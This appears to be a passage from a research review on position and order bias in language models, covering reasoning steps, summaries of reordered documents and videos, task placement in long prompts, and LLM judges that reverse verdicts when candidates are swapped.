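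| Model | Correct first step | Altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Liao and colleagues found that models often failed to recover from an early error, but they changed the content of the first step and kept its position fixed. To show that position matters, they would need to have inserted the same error later and found that it did less harm. Their first step can also be a nearly complete solution, in which case the result shows that models rely on a finished draft. The result is therefore better evidence of weak self-correction than of position bias.

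The "first impression" that Dang and colleagues studied is also different, because it comes before the model writes anything and so has no position in the text. When they deleted the question as soon as a model reached its first answer, the model produced 31% to 53% less redundant reasoning afterward.

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) examines the end of the reasoning. Liu gave small models a finished solution to a school maths problem and had them write only the final answer. The solution might read, "There are 5 boxes of 12 pencils, which makes 60. She gives away 8, which leaves 52." Liu added a wrong number, such as 53, just before the answer. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B copied the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time, even though the correct number was still in the solution.

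The words around the number made a large difference. The table shows how often each model copied the wrong number, X.

| Added text | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89% | 88% |
| "should be X" | 77% | 85% |
| The number alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note: X" | 21% | 34% |

The models therefore did not simply copy whichever number came last. They mostly copied the last number that the text presented as the answer.

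Liu also moved the step containing the correct answer without changing it, which makes this the closest of these studies to a test of position bias. Accuracy rose by 7 points in Qwen and 10 in Llama as the step moved from the start of the solution to three quarters of the way through, and by another 31 points in Qwen and 20 in Llama when the step came last.

Liu also replaced every mention of the correct answer with a wrong number and left the earlier steps unchanged. Accuracy fell to about 8% in both models. When Liu instead cut the solution off just before the answer first appeared, accuracy was 40% in Qwen and 18% in Llama. The models could sometimes finish the calculation, but usually did not when there was a number to copy.

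The effect seems to weaken quickly as models get larger. Qwen2.5 7B copied the wrong number about 10% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B between 5% and 32%. The effect was not universal even among small models, since Gemma 2 2B copied the wrong number in only 12% to 19% of the cases suitable for the test. Worked solutions usually end with the answer, so relying on the last number is reasonable in ordinary text, much as relying on a high rank is in search results. When the models wrote their own solutions, their final answer matched the last number in about 97% of cases.

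Liu's findings are compatible with those of Liao and colleagues because the two studies tested different stages. In the study by Liao and colleagues, models could continue reasoning after the inserted step, and they tended to build on the error. Liu's models could only take an answer from a finished text, so they were more likely to give the nearest stated answer.

### When the answer becomes fixed

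Whether position can still affect a written answer depends on how settled the answer is. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and had it answer at once. They recorded p_i, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise,

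i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_(i−1).

If the probabilities after successive sentences are 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence. Real reasoning often has such a jump. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The models usually reached the boundary well before the end of their reasoning. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. These figures exclude questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning and questions where reasoning added little confidence. In much of the text after the boundary, the models recheck or question their answer, but they rarely change it.

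Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME problems. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model could still use the intact text before the boundary in the first case. But a model that always copied the last number would have changed its answer much more often when the later numbers were altered. The result fits Liu's finding that larger models copy more selectively.

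An answer can also appear early without being settled. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a correct answer as available if the model gives it when stopped, and as committed only if the model also gives it at every later stop. This distinction matters for any test that interrupts reasoning, including Wang's truncation experiment, because order might change an early answer but not the final one.

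Before the boundary, models sometimes assign high confidence to one or more other answers and then drop them. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was more than twice as long when this happened. When it solved a problem twice, it tended to discard the same answers both times, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. These provisional answers are the nearest thing in free-form reasoning to a list of options. They appear in some order, which might influence the one the model keeps.

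### A test with two candidates

None of these studies varied the order in which a model considers the same possible answers. To test the effect of order, researchers could choose questions without options that a model answers in two different ways across repeated runs, such as 36 and 42. For each question, they would write a short check of each answer, equal in length and detail, and insert both checks at the start of the model's reasoning. The check of 36 would come first in half of the runs, and the check of 42 in the other half. The inserted text would end with a sentence that contains no number, so that the second candidate does not appear directly before the answer. The model would then continue reasoning and answer.

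The method Buchanan and Foster used for portfolios can separate the effect of order from a preference for one candidate answer. Suppose that, among runs that end in 36 or 42, the model answers 42 in 70% when 42 comes first and 36 in 50% when 36 comes first. The log-odds of choosing the first candidate are 0.85 and 0, so their average, α, is 0.42. This means the model would choose the first of two equally attractive candidates about 60% of the time. Researchers would also have to report how often the model gave some other answer, which a multiple-choice test does not allow, and rerun identical prompts to measure the noise floor.

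A preference for the first candidate would suggest that early reasoning carries more weight because it comes early, which Liao and colleagues did not test. A preference for the second would suggest a milder form of the copying that Liu found. The researchers could also insert the same two checks after the commitment boundary, where their order should matter less if the answer is already fixed. Finally, they could present 36 and 42 as options A and B, in both orders, and compare the two values of α for the same model and questions.

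Inserted checks are not quite the model's own writing, and the model may give them more or less weight than text it produced itself. Telling the model which candidate to check first and letting it write both checks is closer to ordinary use. However, the checks might then differ in quality between the two orders, so position might not be the only cause of a change in the answer.

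## Does the order of the input change what a model writes?

Prompts without answer options often contain several documents, videos or problems that researchers can reorder. The measured effects of reordering range from a fraction of a sentence in a summary to 94 percentage points of accuracy on maths problems.

### Swapping two documents

Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, had five small or older models summarise two texts at once, in both orders, using 500 examples from each of three datasets. They traced each summary's content with another model, which scored how closely each summary sentence matched each source sentence in meaning. The table shows how many source sentences the summaries drew from the same document when it came first and when it came second.

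| | CNN/DailyMail (news) | XSum (news) | SAMSum (chats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.03 → 4.77 | 3.33 → 3.92 | 2.01 → 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.99 → 5.64 | 4.26 → 4.46 | 3.41 → 2.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.58 → 5.42 | 4.01 → 4.77 | 2.43 → 3.02 |
| Phi-3 | 4.13 → 4.60 | 4.03 → 4.15 | 2.65 → 3.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.71 → 5.09 | 4.54 → 4.77 | 2.60 → 2.93 |

Thirteen of the 15 differences are statistically significant, and in 11 of those 13, the output had more sentences from a document when that document came second. Rahimi and colleagues call the effects modest because none exceeds 0.84 sentences. But for Mistral on CNN/DailyMail, that means 18% more sentences from an article only because it came second.

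Order had less influence on which parts of a document the models used. In 27 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order did not significantly change where in the document the sentences came from. A model might therefore give the second article more space but still draw on the same parts of it.

### Favouring the beginning of a text

Some studies look for position bias in summaries without reordering the source text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They split each source text into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each third, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. By this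 measure, 4.0% to 7.6% of summaries were biased, depending on the model and the dataset.

Because the text stayed in its original order, this measure can't separate a preference for the beginning from a preference for what the writer put there. It also counts only summaries that resemble another third of the text more than the middle. Some will do so by chance, and counting the summaries that lean equally far towards the middle would show how many to expect.

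Alessa and colleagues' attempts to correct the bias raise another doubt about the score. In one, Llama 3 8B wrote separate summaries of about equal length for each third of a review, and the researchers joined them. This should have removed most of any preference for the beginning, but the share of biased summaries rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Shuffling the review's sentences raised it to 11.5%. The score therefore seems to depend on something besides the position of the text.

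Rahimi and colleagues argue that drawing on the beginning of a text is often reasonable, because news articles usually open with the most important facts. They measured where in the source text the content of human and model summaries came from, on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). On CNN/DailyMail, the average position was 0.32 for human summaries and 0.36 to 0.42 for the models' summaries. The models' averages were also later on the other two datasets, so by this standard the models relied on the beginning less than people did.

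*Lost-in-the-Later* reports that in open-ended answers to questions in English, Spanish and Danish, models also tended to favor early text and overlook information that came later. To attribute such a pattern to position, researchers would have to move the same information around and show that models still overlook whatever comes later.

### Summaries of several videos

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave nine models two or four short videos and asked for a separate summary of each. They rotated the order so that every video appeared once in each position. For most videos, they measured coverage, the share of sentences in a human-written reference that GPT-5.1 judged the summary to cover. For news clips, they measured how much of the reference's wording reappeared in the summary.

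Their first measure shows whether earlier or later videos get better summaries:

Σ αₚCₚ / Σ Cₚ,

where Cₚ is the coverage of the video in position p, and the weight αₚ rises evenly from −1 for the first video to +1 for the last. With two videos, this is (C₂ − C₁) / (C₁ + C₂), so coverage of 41% for the first and 59% for the second gives a directional bias of 18%. A model can also neglect the middle without favouring either end, so the second measure, for four videos, is the gap between the middle and the edges:

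(C₂ + C₃)/2 − (C₁ + C₄)/2.

On household videos, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B's coverage in the four positions was 43.9%, 41.2%, 40.5% and 42.9%. Its directional bias was close to zero, but its coverage averaged 2.6 points lower in the two middle positions than in the first and last.

With four videos, the effects were small. Directional bias ranged from −5.7% to 7.1%, and the middle-edge gap from −5.0 to 3.1 points. The gap was negative in 38 of the 54 combinations of model and video type, which suggests that models slightly neglect the middle videos. Some effects were much larger with two videos. On short household videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a directional bias of 17.9% towards the second video, and GPT-5.4 had a bias of 15.0% towards the first. With four such videos, both models favoured later ones by less than 3%.

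Chance may explain some of this variation. Each figure is based on only 27 groups of videos, and most videos have a reference of three or four sentences, so one sentence can change a video's coverage by almost 30 points. But Xu and colleagues read GPT-5.4's summaries and found that the weaker ones for the second video were often vaguer. One mentioned a pit stop and loose tyres where the reference described people changing tyres.

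The models wrote their summaries in the same order as the videos, so a video's position in the prompt always matched its summary's position in the output. The third video might get a worse summary because of its place in the prompt, or because the model had already written two others. To separate these explanations, the researchers showed InternVL3.5-14B all the videos but had it summarise only one at a time. Coverage in the positions that had been weakest rose by 2.9 points with four videos and fell by 4.1 points with two. However, the summaries in the four-video test were also 1.3 sentences longer, and positions selected for poor results tend to do better when measured again. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the position in the prompt or the position in the output matters.

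Longer summaries did not help either. On longer household videos, the middle-edge gap widened from −2.3 points when the prompt asked for two sentences per video to −4.2 when it asked for six. A very short summary can hide a position effect because it omits so much about every video, much as near-perfect accuracy can hide one in an exam.

### One relevant document among 20

Li and colleagues moved the document containing the answer and scored short written answers instead of summaries. Each prompt contained that document and 19 others chosen at random from the same dataset, followed by the question. The document with the answer came first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The table shows the position effect in points, with thinking mode off, based on 500 questions per language.

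| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The average is 4.1 points. By comparison, Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle. Only the smallest model in the table stands out, and DeepSeek-V4 has the same average effect as Qwen3-8B.

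Many of the smaller effects could be noise. Under the same assumptions as for the exams, chance alone would produce an average gap of about four points between the best and worst of five runs on 500 questions. The true gap from chance is probably smaller, because every run uses the same questions. The dip in the middle described earlier is better evidence of a real effect, because most models shared it.

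### Moving the task itself

Context Rot Evaluation, the long-prompt test by Zhang and colleagues, moves the maths problem itself within the prompt. The first section described their result with solved problems around it, but they also tested similar problems without solutions, and unrelated news and encyclopedia articles. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when the problem moved from the end to the middle of a prompt of about 64,000 tokens. The researchers report results with unrelated text for only the first five models.

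| | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | – |

Among solved problems, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 94% to zero, while four models stayed within four points of their accuracy with the problem at the end. Among unsolved problems, every model lost at least 18 points. So a model can seem unaffected by position with one kind of surrounding text but not with another. Some models also lost more accuracy as the input got longer. Among solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000.

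Each condition had 50 problems, so each problem counts for two percentage points, and the margin of error is about 14 points when accuracy is near 50%. Of the 27 changes measured among solved problems at the three lengths, six were significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The fall from 94% to zero is too large to be due to chance, but the small differences in the table are unreliable.

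Unsolved problems still lowered the models' accuracy when thinking mode was on. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 22 points with thinking on, even though thinking had nearly eliminated its position effect on exams. The size of this drop is uncertain, because its accuracy in the middle was 90% instead of 76% with a second random sample. Among the newer models, MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 54 points with thinking on, and GLM-5.1 lost 50 with it off.

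The wrong answers suggest that the models often solved or copied the wrong problem. Across the first five models, 76% of the errors on problems in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of the errors on problems at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because answers are often small whole numbers. At 8,000 tokens with solved problems, all of Qwen2.5 7B's errors matched the answer to the last surrounding problem, an answer already given in the prompt. This resembles Liu's finding that small models copy the last number presented as an answer. With unsolved problems, only 5% of its errors matched the last one, so it must have gone wrong in some other way.

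Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts that contained the problem twice. At 8,000 tokens, adding a copy at the end brought all nine models within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash matched its end-only accuracy and Kimi k2.5 nearly did, but Qwen2.5 7B reached 84% instead of 94% and GLM-4.7-FlashX 78% instead of 90%. These results confirm that the models can solve the problem when it is at the end, but they don't explain why the models fail when it is in the middle, because the models can answer the copy instead.

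Putting both copies in the middle is more informative about the cause, because neither copy is near the end. Among unsolved problems at 8,000 tokens, this raised Kimi k2.5's score from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22% to 70%. The repetition may have helped the models identify which problem to solve. It did not help Qwen2.5 7B, whose score stayed at 4% among solved problems.

The same researchers repeated the test with multiple-choice science questions at 8,000 tokens. All nine models lost accuracy when the evidence was in the middle of the input, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen2.5 7B's 40-point loss was statistically significant. Six of the nine lost more on these questions than on maths problems surrounded by solved problems at the same input length. This suggests that writing an answer does not make a model more sensitive to evidence position than choosing one does, although the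 two tests also differed in subject and difficulty.

### Why the effects differ so much

Li and colleagues found effects of a few points and Zhang and colleagues found some above 90 points, but the two tests differ in which part of the input is moved and what surrounds it.

| What moves | Among similar problems | Among unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Up to 94 points lost | Changes of 2 points in three models; losses of 14 and 32 in two others |
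| The document with the answer | Not tested | Position effects of 1.2 to 9.8 points |

Moving the task within unrelated text had little effect on most models, so distance from the end can't explain the largest drops on its own. The main exception is Qwen2.5 7B, which lost about 30 points. The largest drops occurred when the prompt contained other problems that a model could mistake for its task. In the test with 20 documents, the question always came last, so it was clear what to answer, and randomly chosen documents seldom contain another plausible answer.

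Other studies find that where the task or its instructions appear matters. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the solved examples, the system prompt and the user's message, and observed drastic changes in predictions and accuracy across tasks that included summarisation. In the video study, putting the instructions after two videos instead of before them reduced InternVL3.5-14B's coverage by 4.3 points. In a related check, the researchers confirmed 96 sentences that described the wrong video when the instructions came last and 52 when they came first. The end of the prompt is therefore not always the best place for the task.

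### Evidence position and candidate position

All these experiments test the position of evidence, although the video study mixes it with the position of output. Even in the multiple-choice science test, the options moved with their question and kept their order. The swapped documents are most like candidate answers because more space for one in the summary leaves less for the other, but a model can use both documents, while it can choose only one exam option.

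Li and colleagues tested the same models on both tasks, which allows a rough comparison between the effects of candidate position (in the exam) and evidence position (in the documents). GPT-5.2 had a position effect of 20.8 points on the Chinese exam but only 2.7 with Chinese documents. In Arabic, Qwen3-32B's effect was 29.5 points on the exam and 4.5 with documents, while Qwen3-235B's was 1.3 and 5.5. The questions and prompts differed between the tasks, but a large effect of candidate position evidently does not imply a large effect of evidence position in the same language.

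## Does order sway a model that compares, ranks or scores answers?

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare two texts or pick the best of several. The judge chooses among candidates, as in an exam, but these are long and often none is the correct answer. A benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) launched in April has each model compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compare them again in the opposite order. At launch, the median model reversed its verdict in 45% of the pairs where it named a winner, and GPT-5.4 did worst, at 66%. The benchmark now covers 36 models, with a median reversal rate of 41.3%, and the models pick the story shown first 64.3% of the time.

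### Reversals and slot preferences

A reversal rate counts how often the verdict depends on order, while the share of first-place picks measures which way the verdicts lean overall. Suppose a judge must always name a winner. Let f be the share of pairs in which it picks the first text in both orders, and s the share in which it picks the second text in both. Then

reversal rate = f + s,

first-slot share = 1/2 + (f − s)/2.

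Two judges can therefore have the same reversal rate and very different slot preferences.

| | Same text wins in both orders | First slot wins both times | Second slot wins both times | Reversal rate | First-slot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |

A single model with both of the benchmark's figures would pick the first story both times in about 35% of pairs and the second both times in about 6%. These percentages are rough because one figure is a median over models and the other is a share of choices.

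Noise also causes reversals. A judge that tosses a coin reverses its choice 50% of the time and picks the first slot 50% of the time. A judge whose choices are random but unaffected by order can't exceed a 50% reversal rate on average, so a rate well above that, like GPT-5.4's 66%, is evidence of a slot preference. A lower rate has to be compared with the noise floor, which is how often the judge changes its choice when it sees the same prompt again. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured reversals, slot preference and noise separately for 15 judges, in more than 150,000 evaluations. Most judges were stable when the same prompt was repeated, but their consistency after a swap varied widely, so noise does not explain most of the reversals.

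A judge with a small slot preference can still have a high reversal rate. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's first-slot share was from one half, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. By the formula above, Qwen3 8B must have reversed at least 38% of its verdicts if it declared no ties. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the minimum is 0.4%, but the true rate could be much higher if its reversals went in both directions.

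### How much judges differ

Reversal rates depend heavily on the judge and the texts. When Zarei and colleagues had four judges choose between summaries, the rate was 24% for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers that contain advertising, eight judges averaged 31.4%, and the best judge's rate was 24.4%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7% for GPT-4o mini on one set of long texts.

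These rates are not fully comparable, because the rules on ties differ. If a judge prefers summary A in one order and calls the pair equal in the other, Zarei and colleagues don't count the change as a strict reversal, but *LLMAdBench* counts it as an error. Allowing ties can therefore lower a strict reversal rate without making the judge less sensitive to order.

Models also differ in which position they prefer. The story benchmark found an overall preference for the first text, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), three models that judged summaries preferred the second. When shown each pair in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first in one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) tested models that judge recordings and found that Qwen2.5-Omni consistently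 favoured the first clip and SpeechJudge the second.

Even for one model, the wording of the prompt can change the size of the effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave a small Gemma 4 model two documents that recommended different answers, using 13 pairs of words. The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the prompt. With everything else balanced, the effect corresponds to choosing the first document's answer between about 54% and 71% of the time, depending on the version. The effect was larger when the two documents were identical apart from the answer. That may be one reason why lightly edited stories produce so many reversals, although Fitch tested only very short texts.

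### Are reversals just broken ties?

Two versions of a story that differ by a few edits may be equally good, in which case it does no harm if swapping their order changes the judge's choice. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the close pairs that account for most of a judge's inconsistency often matter least when researchers use the judge to rank models. Shi and colleagues likewise found that the gap in quality between two answers strongly affected position bias, while the length of the texts had only a weak effect.

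*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) varied the difficulty directly, testing five models on 7,609 Italian questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Position bias was almost absent when the models were given the passage that contained the right answer. It grew when the researchers removed the passage, and grew again when they replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. In that last version neither answer was better, so always picking the first did not make the choice worse. But the bias was also strong on pairs where people had preferred one of the texts, such as two replies in an online debate. The researchers had left out the post that the replies were answering, which made them harder to compare.

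Tie-breaking cannot explain all of the order effect. As described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 often identified the flaw in a research plan in one order and still chose the flawed plan in the other. Ebadian and colleagues found the same in weaker models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in only one order, it identified the plan's flaw in its explanation 75.7% of the time.

### What users receive when order decides

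Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, measured how much order effects worsen a judge's choices by comparing those choices with human ratings withheld from the judge. For each of 300 prompts about scenes from ten countries, the judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, chose one of three or four generated images. Seo rotated the images so that the model received each set in three orders. The model always gave its most probable answer, so sampling noise did not contribute to changes in its choices between orders.

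The judge picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% if its picks had been spread evenly across positions. Its choice changed with the order of the images on 59.7% of prompts. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it picked the first image every time, so the chosen image's rating was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending on the order.

Seo checked whether the test itself had caused the preference. The judge had to rank all the images before naming its choice, which might have drawn it to the first label. When it only had to name a choice, it still picked the first image 44.8% of the time. When Seo replaced the letters with arbitrary two-character codes, the figure was 51.8%, so the preference is for the first position rather than for a particular label.

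The larger Qwen3-VL-8B picked the first image 27.3% of the time, almost exactly the even share, but its choice still changed with the order on 43.0% of prompts. The first-slot share alone would not have shown this effect of order. The model may favour different slots for different prompts, or how it judges an image may depend on which images come before it.

The table shows how much better the chosen images were than a random pick, on the 0-to-1 scale of the human ratings.

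| | Gain over a random pick |
|---|---|
| 4B judge, one order | 0.039 |
| 4B judge, majority of three orders | 0.065 |
| 8B judge, one order | 0.097 |
| Always the best-rated image | 0.199 |

The 4B judge achieved a fifth of the possible gain over random choice when it saw the answers in one order, and a third when it took a majority vote across three orders. It gained 0.141 on the 40% of prompts where all three orders led to the same choice, but did slightly worse than random on the rest (−0.030). The 8B judge, however, still gained 0.068 on prompts without full agreement, so discarding every order-sensitive verdict would have thrown away many useful choices.

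Order affected the choices of Seo's 4B judge even when the images' ratings were far apart. Its choice changed on 53.6% of the prompts with the largest rating differences, compared with 62.8% of those with the smallest. The judge may have been too weak to detect some of the larger differences, so prompts that were clear to people may have been close calls for the model.

### When quality changes the preferred slot

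Yin and colleagues found that the same model can favour the first option when the options are good and a later one when they are poor. They used the wall colours described earlier and invented résumés for four professions. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the first of two options from the same quality level, at temperature 1.

| | Highest quality | Second | Third | Lowest quality |
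|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, GPT-4o mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Colours, Claude Sonnet 4 | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Résumés, GPT-4o mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

Llama 3 8B strongly preferred the first colour at one level and the second, equally strongly, at another. These preferences partly cancel out in the average over all four levels, where the model picked the first colour 58.5% of the time, which looks like only a mild preference.

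These effect sizes are not typical of ordinary comparisons, because Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option. Each colour figure also comes from a single pair, such as onyx and obsidian, so something about those two colours might matter more than their quality. The résumé comparisons make this less likely, because they show the same shift.

Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with an internal standard, which inflates good options and penalises poor ones. They acknowledge that this does not explain their results with three options. Among the best résumés, GPT-4o mini chose the first 90% of the time, but at the three lower quality levels it chose the middle one 86%, 92% and 82% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle colour 69% of the time at the lowest quality level, but usually chose the last of three weak résumés.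 Llama 3 8B showed no preference for the middle option. At the second quality level of colours, it chose the first 40% of the time, the middle 10% and the last 49%.

Only Llama's pattern resembles the U shape that causal attention and position encoding tend to produce with long documents. The preference for the middle is the opposite pattern and appears in only some models, so it more likely comes from training.

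Order effects can outweigh biases that receive more attention. When GPT-4o mini compared a man's résumé with a woman's at temperature 0, the candidate in the position the model favoured won 92.8% of the time, while women won 54.8% overall. Randomising the order doesn't solve the problem for an individual candidate, because chance then decides who benefits. Averaging over both orders can also fail, because the candidates tie if the first one listed wins each time. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model repeatedly at a higher temperature.

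### The same models with and without letters

Fein and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between formats, testing five reward models on the same kinds of question presented in two ways. In the first, the user's message listed the options as A to D, and each reply the model scored named a letter, as in "The answer is B", and then gave that option's text. In the second, the message listed the options in a sentence, separated by commas, and each reply was just the text of one option. A reward model scores one reply at a time, but its input still showed where the option stood in the message.

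The researchers moved the correct option and recorded how often it scored highest. They report deviations across positions of 2% to 28%. Each cell of the table below gives two numbers, both in percentage points. The first is the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters A to D, and the second is the gap in accuracy between the first and last place in running text.

| | School maths | MMLU | PlausibleQA (general knowledge) | BigBench (mixed tasks) |
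|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 / 37.2 | 15.0 / 19.1 | 26.7 / 12.8 | 19.8 / 24.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 / 4.4 | 1.4 / 3.3 | 14.3 / 9.5 | 6.1 / 21.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 / 7.5 | 2.0 / 2.1 | 9.2 / 4.0 | 2.4 / 9.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 / 18.2 | 5.3 / 3.1 | 10.8 / 2.2 | 6.1 / 7.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 / 24.3 | 0.8 / 1.8 | 5.9 / 3.1 | 3.8 / 0.0 |

The two numbers in a cell are different measures, so a larger second number does not by itself mean a larger bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of four values is always between about 1.7 and 2.8 times their standard deviation. For Skywork-Llama-8B on maths, the position effect was therefore between 13 and 22 points with letters. It was at least 24 points in running text, so removing the letters made the bias larger. By the same reasoning, removing them also made the bias larger for both Skywork-Qwen models on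 BigBench. This comparison cannot show that the bias became smaller in any cell, because the running-text test covered only the first and last places and the middle might have differed.

The direction of the bias seems to carry over from lettered options to running text better than its size does. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the four newer models favoured the first over the last. But on maths, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest spread across letters of the newer models and the smallest gap in running text, while Skywork-Llama-8B had the smallest spread and the largest gap. Testing a reward model with lettered options would have been a poor guide to the size of its bias in running text.

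Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing a direction from the models' internal activations, as they did for length. For DeBERTa on maths, this cut the spread across letters from 27.7 to 4.3 points and the gap in running text from 37.2 to 8.7. They built a separate direction for each format, so the success of both corrections does not show that the two biases share a mechanism.

When formats differ more, the direction of the bias can differ too. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* tested DeepSeek-V3 on exam questions with ten options and on pairs of responses that people had rated. On the exams, its accuracy was 7 to 20 points higher when the correct option came first than when it came last. On the pairs, its accuracy was 20 to 54 points higher when the better response came second. A general preference for early or late text could not produce both results, though the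 tests also differed in content and number of candidates.

### Do reasoning judges do better?

Reasoning models are usually less swayed by order, though some still have a strong bias. The best evidence comes from a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family, on the four sets of response pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the response that people preferred.

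| | DeepSeek-V3, better response first | DeepSeek-V3, second | DeepSeek-R1, better response first | DeepSeek-R1, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton | 39 | 93 | 60 | 85 |
| Orca | 59 | 91 | 71 | 82 |
| Python code | 61 | 93 | 76 | 79 |
| Truthfulness | 59 | 79 | 73 | 78 |

Accuracy differs between the two orders by an average of about 35 points for V3 and 11 for R1. R1's average accuracy over both orders is only about four points higher, so the models differ mainly in their sensitivity to order. They were also trained differently, so reasoning may not fully explain R1's smaller gap.

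The result is less clear for a second pair of models. On the Emerton pairs, Llama 3.3 70B was 25 points more accurate when the better response came first, while a reasoning model built from it was 11 points more accurate when the better response came second. The researchers tested whether models treat the last option as a conclusion by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. The DeepSeek models then favoured the second response more.

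Norman and colleagues predicted that three newer reasoning judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, would all have a first-slot share within 0.05 of one half. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, with a difference of 0.038. Reasoning and frontier models had less position bias overall than small, cheap ones, but GPT-5.4 had the most reversals of any model when the story benchmark launched.

Judges that grade one text at a time don't compare candidates, but Xu and colleagues found that the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can still sway them. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that train a judge to be consistent by rewarding it for giving the same verdict whichever answer comes first, as well as for being correct. Rewarding correctness matters because a judge can be consistent and still wrong, for instance if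 it always picks the longer answer.

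## Do agents favour tools and products for their place in a list or the length of their description?

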